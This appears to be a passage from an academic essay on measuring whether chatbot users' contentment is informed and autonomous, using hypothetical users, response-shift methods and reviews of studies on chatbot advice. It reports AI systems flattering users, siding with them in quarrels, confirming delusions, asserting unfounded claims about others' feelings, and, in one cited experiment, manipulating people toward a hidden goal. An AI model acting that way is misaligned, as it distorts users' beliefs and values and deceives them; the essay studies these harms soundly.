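Advice to expect less is the hardest of the eight cases, because it is sometimes what a good friend would say. Suppose G and H are keen amateur violinists who have each lost fine control of the left hand. Nothing can be done for G. An operation would very probably restore H's hand, but H hasn't heard of it. The chatbot tells both of them that many people build good lives after losing something they loved, and over several months it helps them find other ways to spend their evenings. Both go from 5 to 8 and say they have made peace with the loss. This is acceptance in G's case, but H is resigned to a loss that surgery could reverse.

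G and H may feel the same, and the chatbot may have used the same words with both. They differ in a fact about H's hand, so the tester should start with the information condition and tell H about the operation. If H calls the surgeon and no longer rates life without music at 8, H's satisfaction was uninformed.

But H may read about the operation and not be interested. H is then like Elster's fox, if the fox still didn't want the grapes once it could reach them. The tester could judge H by the standards H had before the conversations, when H would have wanted the operation. But the same rule would count against G. By the standards of someone who lived for the violin, G's life is worse and will stay worse, so a test that always used the old standards would fail anyone who came to terms with a loss by changing their standards.

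In the passage that Petersen quotes, Sumner describes the standards of the beggar and the housewife as "artificially lowered". Because the same chatbot lowered H's and G's standards in the same way, this phrase does not support the conclusion one would like to reach, that H's standards are artificially low and G's are not.

It would have helped to ask G and H about a policy instead of a verdict, with two questions before the conversations. If you could never play again, would you want help to mind it less? Would you want that help if you could get your hand back? Most people would probably say yes to the first question and no to the second. If G and H did too, G's new standards came from help G would have wanted, while H's go against what H wanted, however content H is now. Like the questions for C in January, these work best when asked early. If asked afterwards, H may say that being able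 to get the hand back makes no difference. Christman's test of whether H would feel alienated from the new standards has the same drawback.

"Expecting less" is also ambiguous. Tonya might predict that her partner will never change, which could help her leave, or she might come to think that she deserves no better, which could lead her to stay. The prediction is a belief that the tester can check against the evidence, and only the thought about what she deserves lowers a standard.

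In the same way, G can give up hope of playing and still think that playing was one of the best things in life. The tester can ask whether being able to play again would be good. Someone who has accepted a loss can often say yes without much distress. Suppose H answers that music was never very important, but said the opposite in the spring and has learned nothing new about music since. The tester then has reason to suspect sour grapes, though not proof, because people do lose interest in things. G might give the same answer, but it would matter less because G has no operation to turn down.

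Most losses are less clear-cut than these. If the operation worked one time in ten and meant six months of pain, H might sensibly decline it. Under the subject's sovereignty, H decides whether the chance is worth taking, based on how much music matters to H. H should know the odds and the costs, and should ideally decide before the chatbot has spent months making music seem less important. It would not be safe for a chatbot to urge everyone to keep trying, because G might then spend years on useless treatments and be disappointed by each of them.

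Some losses can be remedied only by people acting together. Sen's housewife cannot decide by herself that the women of her community will eat when the men do. A chatbot that advised her to accept this might be right about what she could achieve alone, but if it gave all her neighbours the same advice, it would help keep the custom in place. Denton and colleagues note that shared grief and outrage have historically drawn communities together in hard times, and they worry that people who take their distress to a chatbot one by one will feel less pressure to act together. Testing each woman's contentment separately would not reveal this effect on collective action.

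A chatbot often doesn't know whether a loss is permanent, but it can ask. It could have asked H what the doctors said, and suggested a second opinion, before helping H let go of the violin. It could have asked C whether C had tried calling the friend. If it would have given the same advice whatever the answer, it was indifferent, in Klenk's sense, to the most important fact, which was whether the loss was permanent.

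## Measuring the conditions in people

One rating after a conversation cannot separate A, B, C and D, because all four answer 8. A tester needs several ratings, collected in a fixed order:

1. Before the conversation, ask for the 0 to 10 rating. Then ask what the person believes about the parts of life that matter most to them, and what they would want from those parts in a good life.
2. Soon after the conversation, ask for the rating again.
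3. Disclose the chosen facts and check that the person has understood them.
4. Once any shock has passed, ask for a third rating.
5. Ask the person to re-rate the period before the conversation, as they see it now.
6. Repeat the questions after a break of some weeks.
7. Compare the results with those of similar people who had no such conversation.

### The four users, step by step

Suppose everyone answers carefully and nothing else in their lives changes. At the third step, A learns that the chatbot suggests much the same apology to everyone. B learns that the chatbot had heard nothing from the friend, who is still angry. C is told that the friendship is still broken, which C already knew, and D rereads the friend's warm message. Only B has a reason to take back the 8. At the fifth step, the tester asks each of them to reassess the week before the conversation.

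| User | Before | After | After disclosure | Earlier week, re-rated | Third rating minus first | Third rating minus re-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Disclosure alone detects the problem in B's case but counts C's gain in full. The re-rating removes C's gain, because by C's new standards life was already an 8 in the week after the quarrel. But it also removes D's gain, because D now knows that the friendship was sounder that week than it seemed. A zero for D is correct as a measure of whether the friendship improved, but misleading about whether D's present satisfaction is authentic, since D was unhappy then and is content now for a good reason.

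The re-rating has to come after the disclosure. If B still believed the lie and thought the friend had forgiven B weeks ago, B would re-rate the earlier week at 8 and be indistinguishable from D. If B instead thought the friend had forgiven B only yesterday, B would re-rate that week at 5 and be indistinguishable from A.

Follow-up answers can also mislead. If A gives a 6 a month later, the original gain may still have been real, because gains can fade as people get used to improvements, according to research cited by Anderson and colleagues. They suggest measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. A tester could ask A whether the two friends still talk, and ask C whether C regrets letting the friendship go. A's answer is informative, but C's may not be, because someone who has stopped wanting the friendship has little to regret.

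A tester who has already told B the truth cannot find out how long the lie would have kept B happy. She could wait until after the follow-up to tell half of the users, but the delay is hard to defend when the fact is as important as B's. A delay would be easier to justify for a small fact about the chatbot's style.

Unlike the ratings in the table, people's real ratings will also vary slightly at random, so the pattern is more reliable as an average over many users than for any one user. Even without this variation, C and D both give ratings of 5, 8, 8 and 8.

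### Response shift

Health researchers have studied changes like C's for decades, because patients with life-threatening diseases sometimes report that their quality of life is stable or improving. They call this response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study by George Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, yet in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard's team suspected that the participants now judged themselves by a different standard. They proposed asking people, right after the final rating, to rate their earlier selves again. This is the "then-test", and the fifth step of the procedure is a version of it.

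*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives a simple example. Bill rated his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards, but he still has problems. Looking back, he thinks he should have rated the earlier pain 6. His pain fell by three points on the original ratings, but by one point on the then-test, which uses his revised rating.

Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz later divided response shift into three kinds, which Vanier and colleagues illustrate:

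- **Recalibration** is a change in how someone uses the scale. A man rates his back pain 5 out of 10, then has renal colic and learns what terrible pain is like. He now rates the same back pain 3.
- **Reprioritization** is a change in how much the parts of life matter. After a car crash leaves someone with a permanent disability, good relationships may count for more in their quality of life, and physical abilities for less.
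- **Reconceptualization** is a change in what the person takes the question to be about. After a depression, someone may count exhaustion as part of mental health, having previously thought of it as physical.

C's rating could rise from 5 to 8 in any of three ways. The chatbot might describe people whose lives are much worse, leading C to give an 8 to the sort of life C used to rate a 5. C might come to care less about friendship. Or C might decide that a good life is just one without upsets. In the first case, C may be no more satisfied than before, and then there is no gain to test against Sumner's conditions. The other two are changes in C's standards, which the autonomy condition is about.

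The back pain example is easier than C's case because the pain is the same whatever number the man gives it, whereas satisfaction with life depends partly on the person's standards. Vanier and colleagues define response shift as a change in scores that is not fully explained by a change in the thing being measured, so the tester first has to decide what she is measuring. If she is measuring how satisfied C is, C's new priorities are part of that, and the rise may be real. If she is measuring how well C's life meets C's old standards, the whole rise is response shift.

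Finding a response shift does not settle whether the new standard is the person's own. Vanier and colleagues list adaptive preferences among its possible causes, along with coping, learning and growth after hardship. Both violinists, G and H, would show a response shift, although surgery could reverse only H's loss.

### Problems with the then-test

The then-test assumes that people use the same standards for the final rating and the re-rating, since they give both within minutes, and that they remember the earlier period well enough to judge it. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, checked both assumptions by having 24 cancer patients think aloud while answering seven questions. The patients answered before radiotherapy and again at its end, about six weeks later, when they also re-rated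 the week before the first interview.

The researchers compared how patients arrived at their answers, including what they took a question to mean and what they compared themselves with. They found differences between the ratings before and after treatment in 382 of 701 comparisons, and between the final rating and the re-rating, which patients gave in the same sitting, in 401. The then-test is supposed to reduce such differences, but it did not do so here.

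One woman rated her current quality of life 3, comparing it with her life before cancer. She then rated the earlier week 7, comparing it with how she felt now. Because she changed standards between ratings, the difference between them does not isolate the effect of her treatment.

Memory was no more reliable. Patients thought of the right period and described it much as they had at the time in only 60 of 162 re-ratings. For overall quality of life, the question closest to life satisfaction, 8 of 23 did. The sample was small and the patients were seriously ill, but researchers often use the then-test with such patients.

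People may also fill gaps in memory with a theory about how they have changed. They start from how they feel now, ask themselves whether things have got better, and work backwards. Someone who expects a chatbot to help may recall the week before as worse than it was. If A re-rated the earlier week at 3, A's gain would grow to five points without any further change in A's life. Someone who thinks of themselves as always contented may rate the earlier week at 8, and would then look like C.

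These biases can be small. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, medical students re-rated their earlier abilities slightly lower than they had rated them at the time, which raised their apparent progress by 3.3%. Letting them see the two ratings side by side added another 1.4%, so keeping the ratings on separate pages is an easy precaution. But past satisfaction with life is a less definite thing to remember than whether one could read an X-ray. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* concludes from a study of older hospital patients that recall bias probably affects such retrospective reports, and its researchers adjusted the then-test to allow for it.

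Some studies use the re-rating in place of an original one. Researchers asked members of The Phoenix, a US community for people in recovery from substance use, to recall how they felt when they joined and then say how they felt now. *Flourishing during stages of substance use recovery among members of The Phoenix* acknowledges the risk of recall bias but argues that hindsight gives a more realistic view. A test of manipulated contentment that used this method would lose its most useful rating, the original 5, which is the only one the chatbot had no chance to influence. Without it, C would appear to have been an 8 all along.

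### Telling C from D

C and D both think their earlier week was better than they said at the time, C because a standard changed and D because a belief changed. The simplest way to find out which changed is to ask about standards and beliefs separately, before and after the conversation. Some response-shift researchers already do something similar. According to *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, Bruce Rapkin and Carolyn Schwartz measure how people appraise a question, including what they compare themselves with, how they weigh different experiences and what they think the question covers.

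For beliefs, the tester can ask how likely it is that the friend is still angry. For standards, she can describe an imaginary person who has good health, enough money, interesting work and no close friends, and ask how good that life would be for the user. The description stays the same, so a different answer suggests a different standard. The answers might look like this:

| Question | C before | C after | D before | D after |
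|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that your friend is still angry? | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| How good would the described life be for you, from 0 to 10? | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Neither question requires people to remember their earlier answers, because the tester has those on file. If someone's answers to both questions have changed, they may have learned something true and lowered a standard in the same conversation, so the tester would have to look into both changes.

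The tester should add a third question about friends in general, such as how many friendships out of ten survive a serious quarrel. If C's estimate has fallen from seven to two, part of what looks like a new standard is really a changed belief about friends, and the disclosure should include evidence against that belief. If C then rates the described life at 5, C's standards had changed much less than it seemed. If C still rates it at 8, she must examine how the chatbot led C to this view.

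The described life also helps with recalibration, though not completely. If C rates every imaginary life four points higher than before, including one full of friends and one of constant illness, C is probably using the scale differently. If only the friendless life's rating has risen, C's priorities have changed.

General questionnaires about values would be a poor substitute for the specific questions. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for tracking how chatbots shift people's views over time, and gives openness to change as an example of what they cover. C could stop caring about one sort of friendship without any change in scores on scales that broad. But the specific questions make people think about friends, which could affect their overall rating, so the tester should ask for that rating first each time and ask the comparison group the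 same questions.

### Questionnaires on autonomy and authenticity

Psychologists have questionnaires about autonomy and authenticity, but C's answers to one wouldn't show whether C meets Sumner's conditions, because psychologists mean something different by authenticity. *Distilling the concept of authenticity* (Sedikides and Schlegel, 2024) reviews research on the feeling of being true to oneself, which a person can have without meeting either of Sumner's conditions.

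The Authenticity Inventory has 45 items on four topics: knowing oneself, judging oneself without bias, acting on one's own values, and being open with people one is close to. A later model has three parts: living by one's own values, accepting influence from others, and feeling out of touch with oneself. The part about influence is closest to the autonomy condition, but it concerns how a person generally deals with other people, and C might resist influence from everyone except the chatbot.

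Another measure, the relative autonomy index, is based on whether people say they pursue a goal because they want to or because others expect it. A tester could use it for one goal at a time, and ask C why C no longer tries to make up with friends. Sedikides and Schlegel consider it an advantage that people need to know only how they feel about their goals, not their hidden motives. For this test it is a drawback, because C does not know how much the chatbot influenced C to stop trying.

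People are easily misled about where their choices come from. Sedikides and Schlegel describe research in which people felt an action was less authentic if they believed outside pressure had caused it, even when the researchers had planted this belief after the decision. In other research, people who used techniques to manage their emotions felt less authentic, but only if they realised the techniques were meant to change how they felt. An influence that people don't notice therefore may not lower their score. People also tend to credit their true selves with changes they like, so the more pleased C is with the new outlook, the more it may feel like C's own.

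Flattery can raise people's authenticity scores. In *The Authentic Self Is the Self-Enhancing Self* (2023), Guenther, Zhang and Sedikides gave 275 students a personality test and then made up the results. They told some students that they were in the top 8% of their university for important traits such as honesty and kindness, and told others that about 70% of their peers did better. The students then rated statements such as "I feel like the real me" on a scale from 1 to 6. Those with flattering results averaged 4.92 and the others 4.57. False praise for less important traits, such as being outgoing, made no clear difference.

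The gap is modest, and since nobody received neutral results, some of it may come from the students who felt insulted. But the other four studies had similar results. In a diary study of 121 students, people felt more authentic on days when they rated themselves further above average. In another study, 360 people wrote about a past or future time when they were much kinder or much less kind than now. Those who wrote about being kinder felt more authentic, even after adjusting for mood. Even the items on judging oneself without bias were unreliable, since students who thought they were better than average also tended to describe themselves as more impartial about their own faults.

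F might therefore score higher on authenticity because the chatbot flattered F by calling the novel extraordinary. If F cares about being a good writer, the praise concerns the sort of trait for which Guenther and colleagues found an effect. A tester who used the questionnaire to check for undue influence would then conclude that F was under less of it than before.

Low scores on the questionnaires are still useful. If C reports feeling pushed, or says the new view of friends does not feel like C's own, that is a good reason to look at the conversations. A high score doesn't support any particular conclusion, since a person might get one by being autonomous, by being flattered or by not noticing the pressure.

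### People who had no such conversation

People often turn to a chatbot at a bad moment, such as the evening after a quarrel, and many would feel better in a few weeks anyway. If a comparison group of similar people who never used the chatbot went from 5 to 6 over the same period, only two of A's three points could be due to the conversation. The comparison group should also re-rate the earlier week. If they raise their old ratings by a point on average, about a point of C's three-point revision may be ordinary forgetting.

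Comparison with a control group can also reveal a benefit that before-and-after ratings would miss. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to use a wellbeing app called Flourish or to a waiting list. The app has a chatbot that suggests activities, many of which involve other people. Over six weeks, scores for flourishing, which include meaning and relationships, stayed level among students with the app and fell slightly among those without it. Students with the app also reported more positive feelings by the end (a difference of about a third of a standard deviation) and a steeper fall in loneliness. Their negative feelings, depression and anxiety did not clearly change.

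Students on a waiting list know they are missing out, and students with a new app may feel they ought to report a benefit. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out. Two of them work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares. A better design would add a third group who talk to a chatbot about something neutral, to show how much of the effect comes from having any pleasant conversation.

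Conversations in a randomised study can still be unnatural. Mitchell and colleagues note that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording them, and that people willing to take part in a long study are not typical users. Someone with a secret as painful as Celie's might not volunteer.

### Three experiments on chatbot conversations

Three large experiments have measured some of what the procedure calls for, and none of them measured either of Sumner's conditions.

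In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues tested four chatbots in a study of 2,922 people. The chatbots asked participants to savour a good experience, express gratitude to a friend or relative, reflect on what gives their life meaning, or retell their life as a hero's journey. All four groups reported better mood, more meaning, less anxiety and higher life satisfaction than people who talked to a control chatbot. People who began with high anxiety or depression also benefited. Participants also became more interested in seeing a human therapist, which suggests that the chatbots did not simply make other people seem unnecessary.

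Schöne and colleagues describe the gains as short-term. Of the three experiments, theirs is the only one to report life satisfaction as a separate outcome, so it comes closest to the first two steps of the procedure. It doesn't establish why satisfaction rose. The gratitude exercise could lead someone to thank a friend and get closer to them, as A did. The hero's journey changes only how a person sees their past. Like D, one participant might notice for the first time how much courage a difficult year took, and be right. Another might come to see being fired for carelessness as a brave stand against a bad employer. Both would report a better life, and researchers would have to ask what they now believe to tell them apart.

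Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, followed participants for longer. They recruited 2,302 people to match the UK population and had them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with one of eight versions of the chatbot, while a control group discussed hobbies. Everyone answered questions about mood and wellbeing before the conversation, just after it, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers from ten questionnaires into a single wellbeing score.

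At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Even for the most serious problems, the figure was 62%. But advice on personal problems brought no advantage in wellbeing. Right after the conversation, the group that received it scored slightly lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and both groups were roughly back where they had started.

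People who followed the advice later had higher wellbeing than people who did not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, or those who were ready for a change may have been more likely both to act and to feel better. Luettgau and colleagues also warn that people reported their own behaviour and may have said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. Because everybody talked to the chatbot, the experiment cannot show how either group would have fared without it.

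People can follow advice because the reasons are good or because the adviser is charming, so following it is not evidence for or against autonomy. There is some evidence of both motives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them. They did not experimentally vary the flattery, so the analysis cannot show that it had any effect. To learn which participants had followed reasons, researchers would have had to ask them why they acted, and then whether they would have done so had they known how the chatbot came to give that advice.

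*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, includes an experiment on quarrels like those of the four users. The team first compared 11 language models with people. On posts to a Reddit forum where readers had agreed the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two, people imagined being the writer of such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

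In the live conversations, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot did not. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined cases. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. People nonetheless rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Some called the chatbot "objective" or "honest" when it was only repeating their view.

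Cheng and colleagues come closest to measuring the information condition, because they measured a belief that could distort someone's satisfaction. In the imagined cases, that belief can be compared with an independent verdict, and endorsement moved people away from the verdict. The live conversations have no such verdict, so some of those 800 people may well have been in the right, and a critical chatbot may have talked them into a needless apology. There was also no neutral chatbot to show which group had moved, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement.

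The experiments also leave C's question open. Someone who will not call a friend may believe that the friend was at fault, or may have stopped caring whether they make up, and either would lower the same score. Further facts could correct the belief. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, and this made no difference to how much the reply influenced their judgement. But these participants learned only about the reply's source, not that it was one-sided. A tester could extend the live experiment by telling half of the participants that the researchers had set up the chatbot to take their side, and showing them how the quarrel might look to the other person. She would then ask again how right they were, how willing they were to call, and how much they would mind losing the friend.

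## Checking the conditions from transcripts

Experiments like these reach a few thousand people, while the companies that run chatbots hold many millions of transcripts, which a language model can read quickly. A developer could search these transcripts for evidence about Sumner's conditions without questioning users. A transcript contains everything the chatbot wrote, which is much of what an outsider needs to judge how it influenced someone. But it rarely contains a life satisfaction rating, and it cannot show what rating the person would have given after learning the facts.

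*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale attempt at something close to this, using about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

### Three kinds of distortion

The paper studies what it calls situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions don't match their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into thinking that economic needs should override environmental protection. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their view, which they submit because they are short of time.

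Distorted beliefs correspond to the truth version of the information condition. E counts as disempowered because E falsely believes the reconciliation was real, even though E would not mind learning that it was fake. Inauthentic value judgements correspond to the autonomy condition. Sharma and colleagues are close to Sumner here, because they hold that people must discover their values for themselves and that a chatbot can disempower someone even by replacing their values with better ones.

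Misaligned actions have no counterpart in Sumner's theory, which is about how people judge their lives. If A asked the chatbot to write the whole apology and sent it unread, the conversation would score badly for actions, although A's satisfaction would pass both conditions. Also, none of the three categories requires the user to be satisfied. In some of the worst conversations, the chatbot confirmed a user's fear that people were stalking them. Developers should want to know about these conversations, but they are not cases of induced contentment.

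A single transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for distortion. They compare this to a doctor, whose control over a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their own health creates a potential for disempowerment, even if the doctor never misuses that control. The researchers counted a distortion as "actualised" only when the user's own words gave evidence of it.

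| What is distorted | Sumner's condition | Severe potential | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Information (truth version) | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes something up | The user states a new or firmer false belief, or acts on one |
| Value judgements | Autonomy | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot | The user adopts a value from the chatbot, then disowns it |
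| Actions | None | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | The user acts on the chatbot's guidance, then regrets it |

The detailed criteria give sensible results for several earlier cases. Role-play doesn't count as distortion if the user knows it is role-play, and flattery doesn't count if the user knows it is generic and enjoys it anyway. A confident claim about another person's feelings does count, so B's chatbot would probably fail.

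C's case would be harder to catch. Under the criteria, a chatbot that only agrees with the user's value judgements does not count as distorting them, unless it adds its own judgements of other people. The criteria also apply to one conversation at a time. A classifier reading a December conversation would find the chatbot agreeing with a view of friendship that C already holds, and no sign that C thought differently in January.

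### What the conversations contained

The sample came from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were plainly technical or factual and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the three distortions in these conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the originals.

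To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 other conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of them exactly and was within one level of 96%. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe", so the 96% is less impressive than it sounds. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the small model threw out about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

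About 1 in 1,300 of the December conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the rate of severe potential was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. These averages include programming, which made up about 40% of conversations and carried very little risk. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which would include one about a quarrel with a friend, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion. The researchers estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

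Evidence of actualised distortion was rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs (about 720) and 0.018% for actions (about 270). Some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements based on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed. Others sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had drafted and came back upset, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

Where beliefs were at risk, the usual cause was flattering agreement with something the user already suspected, and outright invention was rare. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt, as in B's case. A classifier can't check this, but it can often detect that the chatbot had no evidence. The criteria for actualised distortion include unfounded beliefs as well as false ones, so the classifier would flag B, but also someone whose chatbot had guessed correctly that the friend was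 no longer angry.

Most of these users had asked for the chatbot's verdict, often repeatedly. Anthropic says they gave up their own judgement voluntarily and Claude went along. That is a fair description of someone who says "just tell me what to do", but less so of someone who asks "does he love me?", because that person wants to know the answer and has not agreed to go without it.

### Why no distorted values turned up

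The December sample contained no detected case of actualised distortion of value judgements. A case counted only if the user took on a value because of the chatbot, then rejected it and connected the problem to the chatbot's influence, all within one transcript. C is content with the new view of friendship and sees no reason to reject it. Bognar's indoctrination paradox applies here too, because a search for regret can only detect influence that has partly failed.

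Even people who come to regret such a change may not tell the chatbot. They might tell a friend, or realise it only years later, which Sharma and colleagues note sometimes happens to people who lose themselves in a relationship. The researchers also could not test this classifier properly, because they could not find a positive example to try it on.

If it does work, zero cases in 1.5 million conversations implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 500,000 contain such a complaint. This limit applies only to how often people complain to Claude about a change in their values, so their values could change more often than that.

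### Thumbs up

The researchers also rated more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. About 80% of the clicks were thumbs up. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Among conversations with evidence of actualised distortion, the share was above average for beliefs and well below average for actions. The classifier also flagged some actualised distortion of value judgements, for which the thumbs-up share was below average.

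The contrast between beliefs and actions comes partly from the definitions. A distorted action counts as actualised only if the user regrets it, so low ratings are expected. A distorted belief counts as actualised if the user expresses new conviction, and people who write "you've opened my eyes" are usually pleased. The result is therefore not evidence that people mind bad advice more than false beliefs. It does show that a thumbs-up does not rule out cases like B's, because people who have adopted a false belief may be especially grateful for it.

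There is also no record of how the same users would have rated a franker reply, and people who click these buttons are not typical users. Moderate and severe potential rose over the period, most steeply around June 2025, but the rise is hard to interpret because the mix of people clicking may have changed. Claude may have become more likely to distort people's judgement. Or, as it got better at programming, fewer people may have clicked to report broken code, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback.

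### A preference model's choices

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are raw material for training, and a finished preference model might favour better replies than the ratings do. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations ending in a message that invited a distorting reply, such as a plea to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew such replies from a small model instructed to be as validating and directive as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported the distortion.

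The test used best-of-N sampling, which takes N replies and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. As N grows, the result depends more on how the preference model scores replies. Suppose half of the possible replies to a message are distorting, and N = 5. If the preference model always scored distorting replies below the others, a distorting reply would be kept only if all five were distorting, which has a probability of 0.5^5, or about 3%. If its scores were unrelated to distortion, the rate would stay at 50% for any N.

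The real preference model behaved much more like the second kind. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of distorting replies. This is better than the thumbs data might have suggested, since a preference model that had learned to favour distortion would have raised the rate. But a good preference model had plenty of room to lower the rate on these prompts.

One published example raises doubts about what the test measured. A user with a report due at five has not eaten by early afternoon, is too tired to think, and asks the chatbot to decide what to do. One reply tells them to eat now, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. A second gives nearly the same advice, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The paper presents the first reply as supporting disempowerment. The preference model scored the first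 reply 0.838 and the second −0.139, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means about a 73% chance that a person would prefer the first.

Most people would, and reasonably, because the user asked for a decision and neither reply is likely to change what they want from life. If many of the 360 prompts resemble this one, the experiment is better evidence about bossiness than about manipulated contentment. The researchers also found that Opus 4.5 sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, so the preference model's real effect may be smaller than they measured.

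### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier has trouble with rare events. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 produces induced contentment. A classifier catches 90% of these cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of all other conversations (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it would do this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced contentment | 90 | 10 | 100 |
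| No induced contentment | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations are true cases, or about 8%. In general, if *p* is the share of true cases, the proportion of flags that are correct is

sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The result depends heavily on *p*. If 8% of conversations were true cases, the same classifier would be right about 89% of its flags. A developer can therefore trust its flags much more in conversations about relationships than across all conversations. In the table's example, counting flags would also overstate the number of true cases about elevenfold, since the classifier flags 1.09% of conversations and only 0.1% are true cases.

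These figures are invented, and the classifier in the Claude study must have had a higher specificity. It flagged severe potential for distorted beliefs in only 0.076% of conversations, so its specificity would be above 99.9% even if every flag were wrong. About 13% of those flags would be false alarms if the specificity were 99.99%, and about two-thirds if it were 99.95%. A check on 50 conversations is too small to distinguish between these specificities.

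Sharma and colleagues argue that if their classifiers of actualised distortion were prone to false alarms, they would have produced many spurious detections in a large dataset. This is good reason to think false alarms are rare among all conversations, but they could still be a large share of a few hundred flags. The summaries showed a whole group of mistakes on the scale for treating the chatbot as an authority. The classifier was supposed to find users who called the chatbot "Master", but it also picked up users who made the chatbot call them "Master". The researchers describe their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

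### What to do with a flag

A developer who warned all 1,089 flagged users that their contentment might be induced would be wrong about 999 of them. Some, like D, might begin to doubt a sound judgement. Flags are safer for comparing large groups of conversations, as long as the classifier makes similar mistakes in each group.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) makes comparisons of this kind. Its classifier checked about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and found excessive agreement or praise in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. This partly answers the question of what happened when C defended the friend during the year of conversations. A chatbot that gives in when users push back might at least have conceded the point.

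Anthropic used the situations it had found to write training scenarios about relationships. In difficult test conversations about relationships, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had changed between the two models, so the scenarios may explain only part of the drop. Anthropic also acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

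A Google DeepMind experiment suggests that it would be unwise to guess from a transcript whether manipulation worked. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed public policy, money or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of swaying them, while others read one-sided information cards. The researchers told the chatbot to use manipulative techniques in one condition and gave it only the goal in another. How often it used such techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

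Akbulut and colleagues separate the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. They think that trying to get around someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if the attempt fails. A transcript is good evidence of such an attempt but much weaker evidence about whether a user's satisfaction is authentic. This is because a crude attempt may leave the user unmoved, while months of mild agreement may change what C wants from friends.

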